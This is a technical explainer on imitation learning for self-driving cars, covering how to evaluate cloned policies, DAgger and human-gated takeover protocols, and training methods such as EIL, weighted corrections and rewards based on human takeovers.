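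The average error over all frames isn't enough, as the red light example shows. The developer should also compute the error for the moments when the driver changes what they are doing, such as the second before braking or pulling away.

**A closed-loop test comes next**, in the same kinds of places as the recordings. If the open-loop error is low and the policy still fails, the cause is probably something its own driving brings about. *Iterative Imitation Policy Improvement for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports such failures in a policy cloned from urban driving and tested among vehicles replayed from real traffic. The policy completed between 38.8% and 77.4% of runs, depending on the location, even though its loss included penalties for hitting vehicles and kerbs. The replayed vehicles could not make room for it, which probably made the test harder than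 real traffic.

If the policy has a 6% chance per minute of leaving familiar situations, 50 one-minute runs will contain three departures on average, but there is a 5% chance that they contain none. Longer runs help to distinguish two patterns of failure. If failures cluster at the same junctions wherever the runs start, the policy can't handle those junctions. If failures become more frequent the longer the policy has been driving, even on stretches it handles well after a fresh start, its errors are probably compounding.

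**Starts from disturbed positions** test recovery directly, whereas ordinary runs test it only when the policy happens to go wrong. In a simulator, the developer can start the car half a metre too far right, pointing five degrees off, slightly too fast, or 16 metres behind the parked van and on course to hit it. Each disturbed start needs a matching run without the disturbance for comparison. A policy that passes the van from the lane centre but hits it from half a metre to the right hasn't learned to recover, while one that fails from both positions has a problem with parked vans. The expert should drive the disturbed starts as well, because some are impossible to recover from, and failing those isn't evidence of a fault in the policy.

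The stopped car needs its own version of this test. The developer starts the car at rest with a clear road and a green light, then repeats the run with the same images but with the speed reading briefly set to 2 metres per second at the start. If the policy drives off only in the second run, it is relying on the speed reading. The developer can also test other inputs, such as the car's recent path, by hiding them. The policy has never trained without the hidden input, so a change in its behaviour is only a hint that it relies on that input. Retraining without the input and comparing the driving is a firmer test.

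**Sorting the failures by cause** is the last stage. Yin and colleagues note that the error responsible for a crash can come well before it. They trained a second network to tell the policy's driving from the expert's, and picked out the frame in each run that looked least like the expert's driving. This narrows the search, though unusual driving isn't necessarily bad driving. They also split the failures into two kinds, apparently collisions with vehicles and with kerbs. The mix varied sharply by location, which a single overall failure rate would have hidden. At one roundabout, the first kind ended 55.9% of runs and the second 5.3%, while at another the figures were 17.5% and 40%.

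### Which failures more demonstrations would cure

| What the tests show | Likely cause | Would more ordinary demonstrations help? |
|---|---|---|
| High open-loop error in one type of scene, and failures there too | Too few examples | Yes, if they contain that scene |
| Passes from a normal start, fails from a disturbed one | No examples of recovery | Very slowly, because careful drivers are rarely in those positions |
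| Drives better after retraining without an input | Causal confusion | Unreliably, because the false cue is in the new recordings too |
| Stops correctly, then doesn't move | Reliance on its own speed | Hardly, unless they contain a higher share of starts |
| Brakes or yields only when the hazard is already in view | The expert knew something the sensors didn't record | No |
| Follows too closely, as the recorded drivers do | A shared human habit | No |

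More demonstrations reduce the chance of a first mistake, but limiting compounding errors this way can take a great deal of driving. In the 600-step example, recovery within three seconds cut the bad steps tenfold. If the chance of leaving familiar situations fell only as fast as the open-loop error in Zheng and colleagues' fit, a tenfold cut would take about 200,000 times as much driving. Open-loop error is too poor a guide to driving to take that number literally, but it shows why developers look for recovery examples, whether synthetic or from corrections.

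Resolving causal confusion requires data in which the false cue and the true cause do not always occur together. de Haan and colleagues found the true causes in their simple tasks by training one network that could switch each input on or off. They then let it act with different combinations of inputs and kept the combination that earned the highest reward. This took tens of trial runs on the simplest tasks. Asking the expert what to do in selected situations also worked on those tasks but not on the Atari games, and they did not test either approach on realistic driving.

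Yin and colleagues improved a cloned policy substantially by collecting data on its own mistakes. They let the policy drive, then had a planning program supply better paths starting either shortly before its failures or at the moments when it drove least like an expert. After they added these paths to the dataset and retrained the policy, its success rate rose to between 81.3% and 92.5%, depending on the location and on how they chose the starting moments. The planner knew in advance what every other vehicle would do, so a human supervisor could not have supplied all of these corrections.

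## Running a takeover session

The standard way to collect an expert's answers to a policy's own mistakes is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced it as a loop:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy drive. For every situation it reaches, the expert gives the action they would have taken there.
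3. Add these pairs to all the earlier ones.
4. Retrain the policy on the whole pool and return to step 2.

At the end, the developer keeps the policy that did best on validation data, which may not be the newest. In the parked van example, DAgger would fill the gap at second 3 by pairing the camera image with the expert's steering to the left in the log, even though the car kept drifting right.

Ross and colleagues proved that under DAgger errors need not grow with the square of the drive's length. For the best policy in the series,

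$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;u\,T\,\epsilon_N+\text{a constant}$$

$T$ is the number of steps, $u$ is the recoverability, and $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error any single policy could reach on the situations collected over $N$ rounds. With the figures from the earlier one-minute example, the first term is again 1.8 bad steps. But $\epsilon_N$ now includes errors in situations that poor early policies got into, where the right action may be harder to learn. The proof also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, and a type of loss that simple linear controllers have but deep networks don't.

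A few rounds can be enough in practice. In the same paper, a linear controller learned to steer a kart in a video game from labels supplied by a person. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike.

### Why DAgger suits a program better than a person

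People steer by watching how the car responds, whereas a program such as PDM-Lite computes the same action whether or not the car carries it out. If a person's wheel is disconnected while the policy lets the car drift towards a van, they turn left, see no effect and turn further, so the log records much sharper steering than the situation needs.

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, had this problem with a small drone that was learning to avoid trees. The system logged the pilot's joystick commands but did not send them to the drone. Pilots could easily choose left or right, but they often turned too far. Their labels also came late, because they had to react to the drone's moves instead of carrying out their own. The team added a line to the video showing roughly where the pilot's command would have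 taken the drone, and let the pilot label recordings afterwards at a third of normal speed. They also let the pilot take over to avoid crashes. On an indoor course at 0.35 metres per second, the pilot no longer had to intervene after three rounds. A car at 8 metres per second moves more than 20 times as fast, and faster motion requires slower replay.

In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) had ten people teach a robot arm to separate one object from a cluster. With 60 recorded attempts, policies trained on DAgger-style labels succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 60% for policies trained on ordinary demonstrations. The DAgger-style labels were often inconsistent, and participants had trouble judging an action without seeing its result.

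In a simulated grid world with a perfect supervisor, DAgger's advantage over cloning also disappeared once the policy was flexible enough to represent the supervisor's behaviour. This result applies less well to driving because 16% of moves in the grid world went somewhere other than intended, so the demonstrations already contained recoveries, whereas a careful driver's demonstrations rarely do.

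In one version of DAgger, the expert sometimes controls the car. At each step, a weighted coin toss decides whether the car follows the expert or the learned policy, and the expert's share shrinks from round to round. In Kelly and colleagues' comparison, it fell from 85% in the first round to 44% in the fifth. At ten steps a second, control would change hands about 2.5 times a second in the first round and five times a second in the last. To a driver, this feels like a wheel that responds late and only some of the time. DAgger's results became unstable in the later rounds of their simulation, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag made the human's labels worse.

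### The human-gated procedure

HG-DAgger, where HG stands for human-gated, gives the person uninterrupted control during each correction. Kelly and colleagues' procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a first policy by behavioural cloning.
2. Let it drive while the human watches.
3. When the human judges that the car has entered an unsafe situation, they take over. The software logs how uncertain the policy was at that moment.
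4. The human drives back to a safe and stable position. The software records what the policy's sensors capture and what the human does.
5. The human hands control back, and the policy drives until the next takeover.
6. After a set number of runs, add the recorded corrections to the pool, retrain on all of it, and start the next round.

The switching rule, written as a formula, is

$$a_t=g(x_t)\,\pi_H(x_t)+\big(1-g(x_t)\big)\,\pi_N(o_t)$$

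where $a_t$ is the action the car carries out, $\pi_H$ is the human and $\pi_N$ is the policy. The gate $g$ equals 1 when the human considers the situation $x_t$ unsafe and 0 otherwise. The human responds to the full situation $x_t$, while the policy has only its observation $o_t$.

The training set includes only the steps where $g=1$. This excludes labels given without control of the car, which were the weakness of DAgger when people supplied the labels. But it also excludes the system's drift towards the van, so the policy learns only how to get out of the situation and gets no direct signal that the drift was wrong. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, criticise the method for leaving the system's own driving unused.

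The paper also states in a footnote that the procedure is unsuitable wherever the human cannot quickly recognise an unsafe situation and react to it. Quick reactions are necessary because the policy actually drives into unsafe situations, and only the human stops it.

### What the experiment found

On the two-lane road with stationary cars, the policy received distances, heading and speed as numbers, not camera images, and output steering and speed commands. Kelly and colleagues trained a first policy on 10,000 human labels. They then added five rounds of about 2,000 labels for each method, so the cloning policy trained on as much human driving as the others. The last HG-DAgger round produced fewer labels because the policy rarely needed correcting.

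In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than either alternative. The team then tested policies trained on a real car, an MG, driving among simulated obstacles in five fixed layouts:

| Training | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The HG-DAgger policy's steering was also 21% closer to the human's than the DAgger policy's was, when comparing how often each steering angle occurred. Kelly and colleagues warn that the small amount of on-road data limits the statistical significance, and present the result only as a sign that the method deserves further testing on real cars.

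The reported rates imply that the cloning and DAgger tests each covered about one kilometre. A policy that averaged one departure per kilometre would complete 37% of such tests with no departures, so the difference between DAgger and HG-DAgger could easily be chance. The six departures under cloning are less likely to be chance, though several may have had the same cause. The HG-DAgger supervisor also had to watch all the driving that produced no labels, so equal label counts don't mean equal human time.

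### A threshold learned from takeovers

The uncertainty that the software logs at each takeover has a second use. Kelly and colleagues built the policy as an ensemble, a set of networks that learn the same task and each propose an action. Where the training data is plentiful, the networks tend to agree, and where it is thin, they tend to differ. If $v_1$ is the variance of their steering proposals and $v_2$ that of their speed proposals, the policy's "doubt" is

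$$d=\sqrt{v_1^2+v_2^2}$$

The threshold is the mean doubt over the last quarter of the logged takeovers, so with 40 takeovers it would be the mean doubt over the last ten. The calculation omits the early takeovers because they concern policies that the developer has since replaced.

To test whether the threshold predicts danger, the team started a simulated car from some positions where the policy's doubt was below the threshold and others where it was above. All the starts had obstacles less than 8 metres ahead and a heading at most 15 degrees off, so recovery was still possible from the high-doubt starts. The policy had one collision per 1,650 metres from low-doubt starts and one per 130 metres from high-doubt starts. Road departures were about 20 times rarer from low-doubt starts. For a policy trained on the real car, the threshold was also close to the best possible value for separating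 free road from obstacles and verges across 40 random layouts.

That makes doubt useful for deciding where to test next, but less useful as a substitute for the supervisor. The threshold is an average of the doubt at each takeover, so some takeovers must have happened at lower doubt, and a machine using the threshold would have let the policy keep driving in those cases. A supervisor who habitually takes over late may also raise the threshold, if doubt rises as the car gets closer to trouble.

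### Human gates and machine gates

An automatic gate can determine when the expert takes over, which could spare people hours of watching. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained a second network to predict when the policy's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a fixed amount. Their method, SafeDAgger, gives the expert control at those moments and trains the policy only on them. In a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the expert, a policy trained only by cloning the expert completed its test laps with the gate active. The expert drove 7.1% of the time without traffic and 10.8% with traffic. After three rounds of training, the policy drove perfectly without the gate. But the gate's comparison ignored braking, so a policy that steered correctly but failed to brake would count as safe.

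Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) argued in *EnsembleDAgger* that a fixed limit on how far the policy's action may differ from the expert's is too strict on an open road and too loose beside a wall. Their policy may act only if its action is close to the expert's and its uncertainty is low. They reason that experts avoid dangerous places, so unfamiliar situations are more likely to be dangerous. They set both limits by hand and tested the method on a simulated pendulum and a simulated running figure, not on driving. The rule requires the expert's action whenever uncertainty is low, so a human expert would still have to supply actions while not controlling the car.

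High doubt and danger don't always coincide. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows a simulated drive in which the ensemble's doubt stays low when the car ahead suddenly turns right. In another drive, doubt triggers a takeover request on a curve that the policy could already handle.

AIM instead learns its gate from corrections. After two supervised runs, a network learns to score the expert's actions −1 and the policy's actions +1 where the two clearly differ. Further training spreads these scores to the moments before a correction, so that the gate can respond before the mistake. AIM calls the expert when the score is above the 95th percentile of scores on the policy's own driving, and returns control once the policy's proposed action is close to the expert's. Some moments will always be in the top 5%, however well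 the policy drives, so a score below the threshold doesn't show that the driving is safe.

With a budget of 2,000 steps of expert attention in the MetaDrive simulator, AIM's policies reached their destination in 82% of test runs, against 61% for HG-DAgger, 60% for EnsembleDAgger and 84% for the expert. The gap between AIM and HG-DAgger depends heavily on which steps count toward the budget. HG-DAgger's supervisor watches every step, so its budget ran out after 2,000 steps of driving. For AIM, only steps involving the expert counted, so it got 7,700 steps of driving and about twice as many corrections. That is fair in a simulator, where nobody has to watch, but on a public road someone would have to watch all 7,700 steps. Trained networks stood in for the humans throughout, and Cai and colleagues list the lack of a human study as a limitation.

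| | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | EnsembleDAgger | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what decides? | The supervisor | A network that predicts differences in steering | Limits on doubt and on the difference from the expert | A network trained on corrections |
| When must the expert be alert? | Always | When called | At nearly every step | In the first two runs, then when called |
| Which errors can it miss? | Those the supervisor notices late or not at all | Failures to brake | Small errors that matter close to an obstacle | Errors unlike those in past corrections |
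| How often can control switch? | As often as the supervisor chooses | Every frame | Every step | Within a step or two |

Frequent switching also causes problems. Kobayashi (2025), in *CubeDAgger*, points out that a person called in by a machine needs time to respond, and that a sudden change of command can destabilise a moving robot. CubeDAgger therefore blends the actions of the expert and the ensemble instead of switching between them. A four-legged robot trained this way learned to scoop up balls with a net in 30 minutes of interaction. In a car, blending would mean that the steering no longer exactly followed the driver's input, which is close to the original problem with DAgger.

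On the road, a human gate, where the driver decides when to take over, is the better choice. A machine gate, where the system decides, can still flag moments of high uncertainty for later review. In a simulator, a missed error does no harm, so a machine gate can save significant human time.

### A practical protocol

No study has tested a complete protocol for road sessions, so the following combines the published procedures with what their weaknesses suggest.

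Every supervisor should get the same written instruction. It could read, "Take over when the car is heading for trouble and has not begun to correct by the time you would have. Then drive as you normally would. If you feel unsafe, take over at once, whatever the reason." How readily supervisors should step in depends on what the training method assumes about the driving they don't interrupt. The developer has to keep that threshold the same within a round, or the takeover counts will not be comparable. Supervisors should not exaggerate their steering to make a point, because the policy will copy it.

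**The time to hand back** is when the car is stable and the hazard is behind it. In the van example, this is second 10, when the car is back in the lane centre. Second 6 is too early because, although the clearance is an acceptable 0.5 metres, the car is still beside the van and the policy has just handled this van badly. Waiting until second 20 would add only ordinary driving. If a second takeover follows within a few seconds, the supervisor may have handed back too early. The best takeover length also depends on the training method, as some methods need only the moment of takeover.

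**The log should cover the whole drive**, even if the first training run will use only the corrections. Peng and colleagues trained two mobile robots in under 15 minutes each, storing the following every 0.2 seconds:

- the observation;
- the action the policy proposed, including while the human was in control;
- the human's action, if there was one;
- whether the human had control;
- the next observation.

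For a car, the developer should also record the command the car actually carried out, the policy's version and uncertainty, the supervisor's identity, and a spoken reason after each takeover. The total distance driven is needed to calculate takeovers per kilometre. Peng and colleagues updated their policy continuously during the session. On a road, it is safer to test each new version in a simulator first and then keep it unchanged for the whole round, so that the supervisor knows how the car tends to behave.

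**A session should stop early** after a near miss, when the supervisor is tired, or when weather or traffic goes beyond what the plan allows. It should also stop if the same failure keeps recurring, because more corrections of that failure add little until the policy has trained on the earlier ones.

Otherwise, the developer can end a round at a set number of labels, but reaching that number takes longer as the policy improves. At ten labels a second, 2,000 labels take about 33 corrections of the same length as the one for the van. If the policy needs one takeover every 10 kilometres, collecting them takes 330 kilometres of driving, or about 11 hours at the speed in that example. If it needs one every 100 kilometres, collecting them takes more than 110 hours, so later rounds need a time limit instead.

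The series of rounds can end when takeovers per kilometre stop falling on comparable routes. Even if a round has no takeovers in 300 kilometres, the true rate could still be as high as one per 100 kilometres, at 95% confidence.

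## Training on what the driver corrected and what the driver let pass

After a takeover session, the developer has logs in which both the policy and the supervisor drove, and has to decide which steps to train the policy to imitate. Suppose a log covers ten seconds at ten steps a second. The policy drives for the first 60 steps, then the supervisor takes over for the other 40.

Like the parked van log, it contains driving the supervisor let pass, presumably bad driving just before the takeover, and a correction. If the developer takes the last 15 system steps as the bad stretch, three training methods use the log as follows:

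| Method | 45 steps the supervisor let pass | 15 steps before the takeover | 40 steps of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole log | Copy | Copy | Copy |
| HG-DAgger | Discard | Discard | Copy |
| Expert Intervention Learning | Mark as good enough | Mark as bad | Copy |

Copying the whole log trains the policy to drift towards the van as well as to escape from it. HG-DAgger avoids this but leaves out 60% of the log. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues introduced in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), uses all 100 steps. It treats the 45 accepted steps as good enough but doesn't copy them, because the supervisor might have driven them differently.

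### How EIL turns the log into a training loss

EIL trains a score function $Q_\theta(s,a)$, which gives the cost of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Its parameters are $\theta$. The policy scores every action on a fixed list and takes the one with the lowest cost. Each part of the log puts a constraint on these scores:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q_\theta(s,a) &\le B && \text{for } (s,a)\in G\\
Q_\theta(s,a) &> B && \text{for } (s,a)\in \bar G\\
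Q_\theta(s,a) &< Q_\theta(s,a') && \text{for } (s,a)\in I \text{ and every other action } a'
\end{aligned}
$$

$G$ is the set of steps marked good enough, $\bar G$ the set marked bad, and $I$ the set of correction steps. $B$ separates acceptable costs from unacceptable ones. Spencer and colleagues set it to 0, since only a cost's position relative to $B$ matters.

A step can belong to both $\bar G$ and $I$. If the supervisor needs half a second to get the car out of trouble, the developer can also mark the first five correction steps as bad. At those steps, the human's action has a cost above $B$, but still the lowest cost of any available action. Spencer and colleagues did not need to do this when the supervisor was skilled.

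Training can't usually satisfy every constraint, so EIL penalises each violation by its size. The combined loss is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal L(\theta)=\;&\sum_{(s,a)\in G}\max\big(0,\,Q_\theta(s,a)-B\big)+\sum_{(s,a)\in\bar G}\max\big(0,\,B-Q_\theta(s,a)\big)\\
&+\lambda\sum_{(s,a)\in I}\;\sum_{a'\neq a}\max\big(0,\,Q_\theta(s,a)-Q_\theta(s,a')\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much copying the corrections matters compared with respecting the good and bad labels. Spencer and colleagues used 1.

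For example, suppose the only actions on the list are steering left, going straight and steering right. During the drift, the system steers right, which has a cost of −0.4. This step is marked bad, so the loss is 0.4, and training raises the cost of steering right in that situation. During the correction, the human steers left. If the costs are 0.2 for left, 0.1 for straight and 0.5 for right, the loss is 0.1, because the cost of steering left is 0.1 higher than the cost of going straight.

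With $B=0$, a function that gives every action a cost of zero has no loss under this formula, even though it can't tell good actions from bad ones. A developer who implements EIL should therefore require a small margin, for instance that bad actions have a cost of at least $B + 0.1$.

Another problem, raised by a reviewer in the paper's published peer reviews, is that the ranking constraints contradict each other if a supervisor sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. This is true of the strict constraints, but the loss still reaches zero when left and right have the same cost and driving into the obstacle has a higher cost, so the policy doesn't average left and right into a collision. It could still switch between them from one step to the next, which would be dangerous close to the obstacle.

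Spencer and colleagues also proved a guarantee like DAgger's. After $N$ rounds, at least one of the policies has an expected loss of at most $\epsilon_N+\gamma_N$ on its own driving, where $\epsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best single setting of $\theta$ over all the rounds and $\gamma_N$ is a remainder that shrinks towards zero as rounds are added. The proof also covers training on the good and bad labels alone, so in principle logs that record only when someone pressed an emergency stop would be enough. Like DAgger's guarantee, this one doesn't cover deep networks. It also limits the loss rather than the number of crashes, so a policy with a low loss can still drive badly if the labels are wrong.

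### Why copying corrections can leave the error in place

HG-DAgger's loss covers only the steps where the supervisor is correcting. Therefore, a policy that recovers exactly as the supervisor would has zero loss, even if it gets into trouble as often as before. Spencer and colleagues give a small example of this in their appendix.

A car comes to a junction where it can go left or right. Left leads to a second junction, which the supervisor considers a bad place to be, so the supervisor always takes over there and turns left. Going right avoids the second junction altogether. There are four possible policies, and each bad step or wrongly copied action costs one point:

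| First junction | Second junction | Loss from bad steps | Loss from copying corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 |

A policy that always turns left fits the corrections alone as well as one that avoids the second junction. HG-DAgger may learn to always turn left, and the supervisor would then have to take over on every trip. In the parked van example, the equivalent policy drifts towards every van and then swerves away skilfully. EIL's bad labels rule out policies like these.

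But the example leaves out demonstrations. A single demonstration that goes right at the first junction would settle the matter, and Kelly and colleagues did train their policy on human driving before its first correction. The argument shows that corrections can't replace demonstrations, though it is less clear how much this matters when a developer has both.

### The test on a small car

Spencer and colleagues compared the methods on a one-tenth-scale car with a laser scanner and a map. The car's possible actions were 64 short paths. Each path's score was a weighted sum of five features, such as its curvature and its distance from the nearest obstacle, so training only had to find five weights. When the human drove, software matched the driving to the most similar of the 64 paths.

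The task was a sharp right turn, and each method had 24 rounds of 70 steps. The table shows how many steps each method needed before the car reliably made the turn without a collision. The other columns describe the car's driving after all 24 rounds. Jerkiness is based on how fast the steering changed.

| Method | Human steps needed | Total steps needed | Jerkiness | Mean distance from obstacles |
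|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Over 1,680 | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

On the real car, cloning never learned to make the turn without collisions. HG-DAgger did, and it needed 28% fewer human steps than EIL and half as much driving overall. But its final policy weaved, and its steering was 61% jerkier than EIL's. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to HG-DAgger's training data, which consisted largely of sharp recoveries. EIL also trained on the smooth driving that the supervisor had let pass.

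In simulation, where a program acted as the supervisor, EIL did need fewer expert steps than HG-DAgger. The difference between simulation and the real car is a reason not to rely on either count. The real-car results also cover only one corner and include no measure of variation.

A reviewer called the comparison possibly unfair to HG-DAgger because HG-DAgger used about half as many samples. This objection applies less to the smoothness result, for which both methods had the same number of rounds. Jerkiness alone is also a poor measure of driving, since the smoothest policy in the table kept crashing. It remains unclear whether the benefit carries over from five weights to a network with millions of parameters.

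### When silence counts as approval

EIL treats the supervisor's silence as approval, so the accuracy of its "good" labels depends on how readily the supervisor steps in. Spencer and colleagues varied this in simulation, using a program as the supervisor. The program took over whenever it scored the system's action as worse than a set threshold, and they tried five thresholds.

An over-eager supervisor slowed learning because it prevented mistakes the policy could have learned from, and it also had to do more of the driving. If the supervisor drives all the time, the method becomes ordinary cloning. An over-passive supervisor gave too little feedback of any kind. An intermediate level of intervention worked best, and Spencer and colleagues advise supervisors to be patient when they can. On a public road, safety limits how patient a supervisor can be.

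Inconsistent supervisors limit what the policy can learn, as in the simulated racing game. No single set of scores could fit that expert's conflicting labels, so the trained policy depended heavily on its random initial weights. The learner had the same internal features as the expert and could have represented the expert's scores exactly, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the limit.

EIL also treats silence as all-or-nothing evidence. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, treat it as a matter of degree. In their model, the chance that a supervisor takes over is

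$$P(\text{takeover})=\Phi\big(Q_H-\hat Q_R-c\big)$$

In this formula a higher $Q$ is better, the reverse of EIL's convention. $Q_H$ is the value of what the supervisor would do, $\hat Q_R$ is the average value of what they expect the system to do, and $c$ is the effort of taking over. $\Phi$ uses the standard normal distribution to turn the result into a probability.

If $c$ is 0.5, the supervisor stays silent 69% of the time when they expect the system to do as well as they would, and 31% of the time when they expect it to do one unit worse. Silence is then useful evidence, because it is more than twice as likely when the driving is good. If $c$ is 2, the figures are 98% and 84%, and silence is very weak evidence. A driver whose hands are already on the wheel has a lower $c$ than a passenger who has to reach for a stop button, so the driver's silence should carry more weight.

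Korkmaz and Bıyık's method came first or tied for first on a moon-landing game and three simulated robot-arm tasks. However, the simulated supervisors in those tests took over according to the formula the method assumes, and human supervisors may not follow that formula.

Instructions also affect what trainers mean by silence. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes studies in which people trained a program with rewards and punishments. Some trainers rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones, while others mainly punished. In another study, researchers told some trainers that their silence would count as praise and others that it would count as criticism, and the program had to interpret each trainer's silence accordingly to do well.

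When a supervisor lets the car's driving pass, the label for that driving should reflect only what the supervisor was told to correct. If supervisors are told to take over only when the car is heading for trouble, the lack of a takeover suggests that it wasn't. It doesn't show that the car was in the right lane or that the ride was comfortable, and it shows nothing if the supervisor wasn't watching.

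### Giving corrections more weight

EIL needs a list of actions to compare, which a policy that outputs a steering angle doesn't have. A simpler option is to keep the behavioural cloning loss and change the weights $w_i$ of the examples. Corrections are usually a small part of the data, so without extra weight they have little influence.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) used a method called intervention weighted regression, which puts the corrections in one pool and everything else in another, and draws equal numbers of examples from each during training. In the ten-second log, each correction step would count 1.5 times as much as a system step. They kept the system's driving because a policy trained without it can change a lot between rounds and start making new mistakes where nobody has corrected it.

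They tested this on a simulated robot arm, which people took over by moving a smartphone. All the methods below used the same amount of human control. The figures are success rates.

| Training | Threading a rod through a ring | Loading a coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| First policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Weighted corrections plus system steps | 87.3% | 87.5% |

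Applying the weighting to the data collected with HG-DAgger raised success from 75.3% to 87.3% on threading and from 69.6% to 85.6% on the coffee machine. The gain therefore came mainly from how the method used the data, not from better data. Keeping the system's steps without giving the corrections extra weight yielded only 74.7% on threading.

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) also separates out the pre-takeover window. Its method, Sirius, raises corrections to half of the training data, drops the pre-takeover window, keeps demonstrations at their share of the original pool and fills the remainder with accepted system driving. The table shows each part's share of the training for an example pool of 10,000 steps, with 2,000 steps of demonstration, 7,000 of accepted system driving, 300 from pre-takeover windows and 700 of correction.

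| Method | Demonstrations | Accepted system driving | Pre-takeover window | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying everything | 20% | 70% | 3% | 7% |
| HG-DAgger | 74.1% | 0% | 0% | 25.9% |
| Mandlekar and colleagues | 10.8% | 37.6% | 1.6% | 50% |
| Sirius | 20% | 30% | 0% | 50% |

Compared with a demonstration step, Sirius gives each correction step in this pool about seven times as much weight and each accepted system step less than half as much. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues set the window to 15 steps, as Spencer and colleagues did, but they chose it because their operator took about two seconds to react, which was about 15 steps for their robot. In a system that runs at ten steps a second, two seconds is 20 steps, so a developer should work out the window in seconds rather than copy the step count.

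On two simulated robot-arm tasks, performance peaked when corrections made up half the training data, and treating any specially weighted class as ordinary system driving lowered performance. Sirius also outperformed Mandlekar and colleagues' method on all four tasks, two of them on a real robot. Only one person supervised each task, so the best settings may partly reflect that person's habits.

Intervention counts also helped the team decide which runs to store. On one simulated task, they kept only 500 of more than 3,000 recorded runs, discarding those with the fewest interventions first. The resulting policy did at least as well as one trained on all the runs.

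Making corrections half of the training data may be too much for a car. Mandlekar and colleagues chose tasks with narrow passages where a small error means failure, and they describe driving as more tolerant of error, though squeezing past a van resembles those tasks more than keeping to a lane does. The weaving small car also shows what can happen when emergency manoeuvres dominate the data. Developers should therefore tune the share of corrections in closed-loop tests that measure comfort as well as collisions.

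### The same reading applied to production cars

Ren and colleagues applied the three-part reading to their production-car takeovers. They counted the last six seconds before a takeover as bad, and the earlier system driving and the human driving afterwards as good. In the ten-second log, all 60 system steps would be bad. The window is six seconds long because their policy outputs six-second paths, so any path recorded less than six seconds before a takeover includes the takeover. For example, a path recorded two seconds before the takeover contains two seconds of the system's error and four seconds of the human's correction.

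The test set was 587 scenes rebuilt from takeover logs kept out of training, with the other traffic replayed. The deployed policy succeeded in 70.9% of them. Even the crude method of training it further to copy the recorded paths raised this to 75.3%. Successes rose from 20 to 30 out of 47 on unprotected left turns, but fell from 213 to 208 out of 245 when another vehicle cut in.

Ren and colleagues' full method reached 81.6%. It first trains a separate network to rank possible paths, giving recorded paths in the six-second window a tenth of the normal weight as examples to imitate. If this network ranks another path clearly above the recorded one, the policy trains on that path instead. They did not test the reduced weight separately, so its share of the gain is unknown.

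One of their comparisons involves driving that the supervisor let pass. The full method replaces paths only within the six-second window. When they allowed replacements throughout the system's driving and accepted any path that scored higher, success fell from 81.4% to 79.4%, or by 12 scenes out of 591. They changed both rules at once, so either change could have caused the drop, but the result fits the view that accepted driving is usually best left alone.

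## Training on the takeover as a penalty or a preference

Copying corrections teaches a policy to recover from bad situations, but the takeover itself is also useful information. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The policy should learn to avoid that situation rather than copy the braking.

A developer can teach a driving policy to avoid actions that lead to takeovers by giving each step of driving a numerical reward and making it negative when a human takes over. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy by trial and error to maximize its total reward over the whole drive, so an action can be penalized for trouble it causes several seconds later.

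### Driving on as the reward

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), from the British company Wayve, trained a small electric car on 250 metres of private road. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and the run ended when the safety driver took over. The total reward therefore reflected distance travelled, and the policy maximised it by driving as far as possible without a takeover.

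The policy started with no knowledge of driving and worked from a single camera. After each run, the safety driver put the car back in the lane centre while the software trained for about 25 seconds.

| Policy | Training | Takeovers on the 250 m road |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 runs, 37 minutes | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 runs, 15 minutes | 0 |

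These are the best results for each version, on the road it trained on and at no more than 10 km/h. They show that a takeover signal can teach lane following, but the car faced no traffic.

Kendall and colleagues identify two weaknesses of the reward. A policy can avoid takeovers by avoiding difficult manoeuvres, such as turning across oncoming traffic, and the signal gets weaker as the driving improves. At 8 metres per second and ten steps a second, a car that needs one takeover every 100 kilometres goes 125,000 steps between takeovers.

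Trial and error also makes the safety driver's job harder. The software added random disturbances to the policy's commands so that the car would try new actions. Larger disturbances gave more varied data but made the car's behaviour harder to anticipate.

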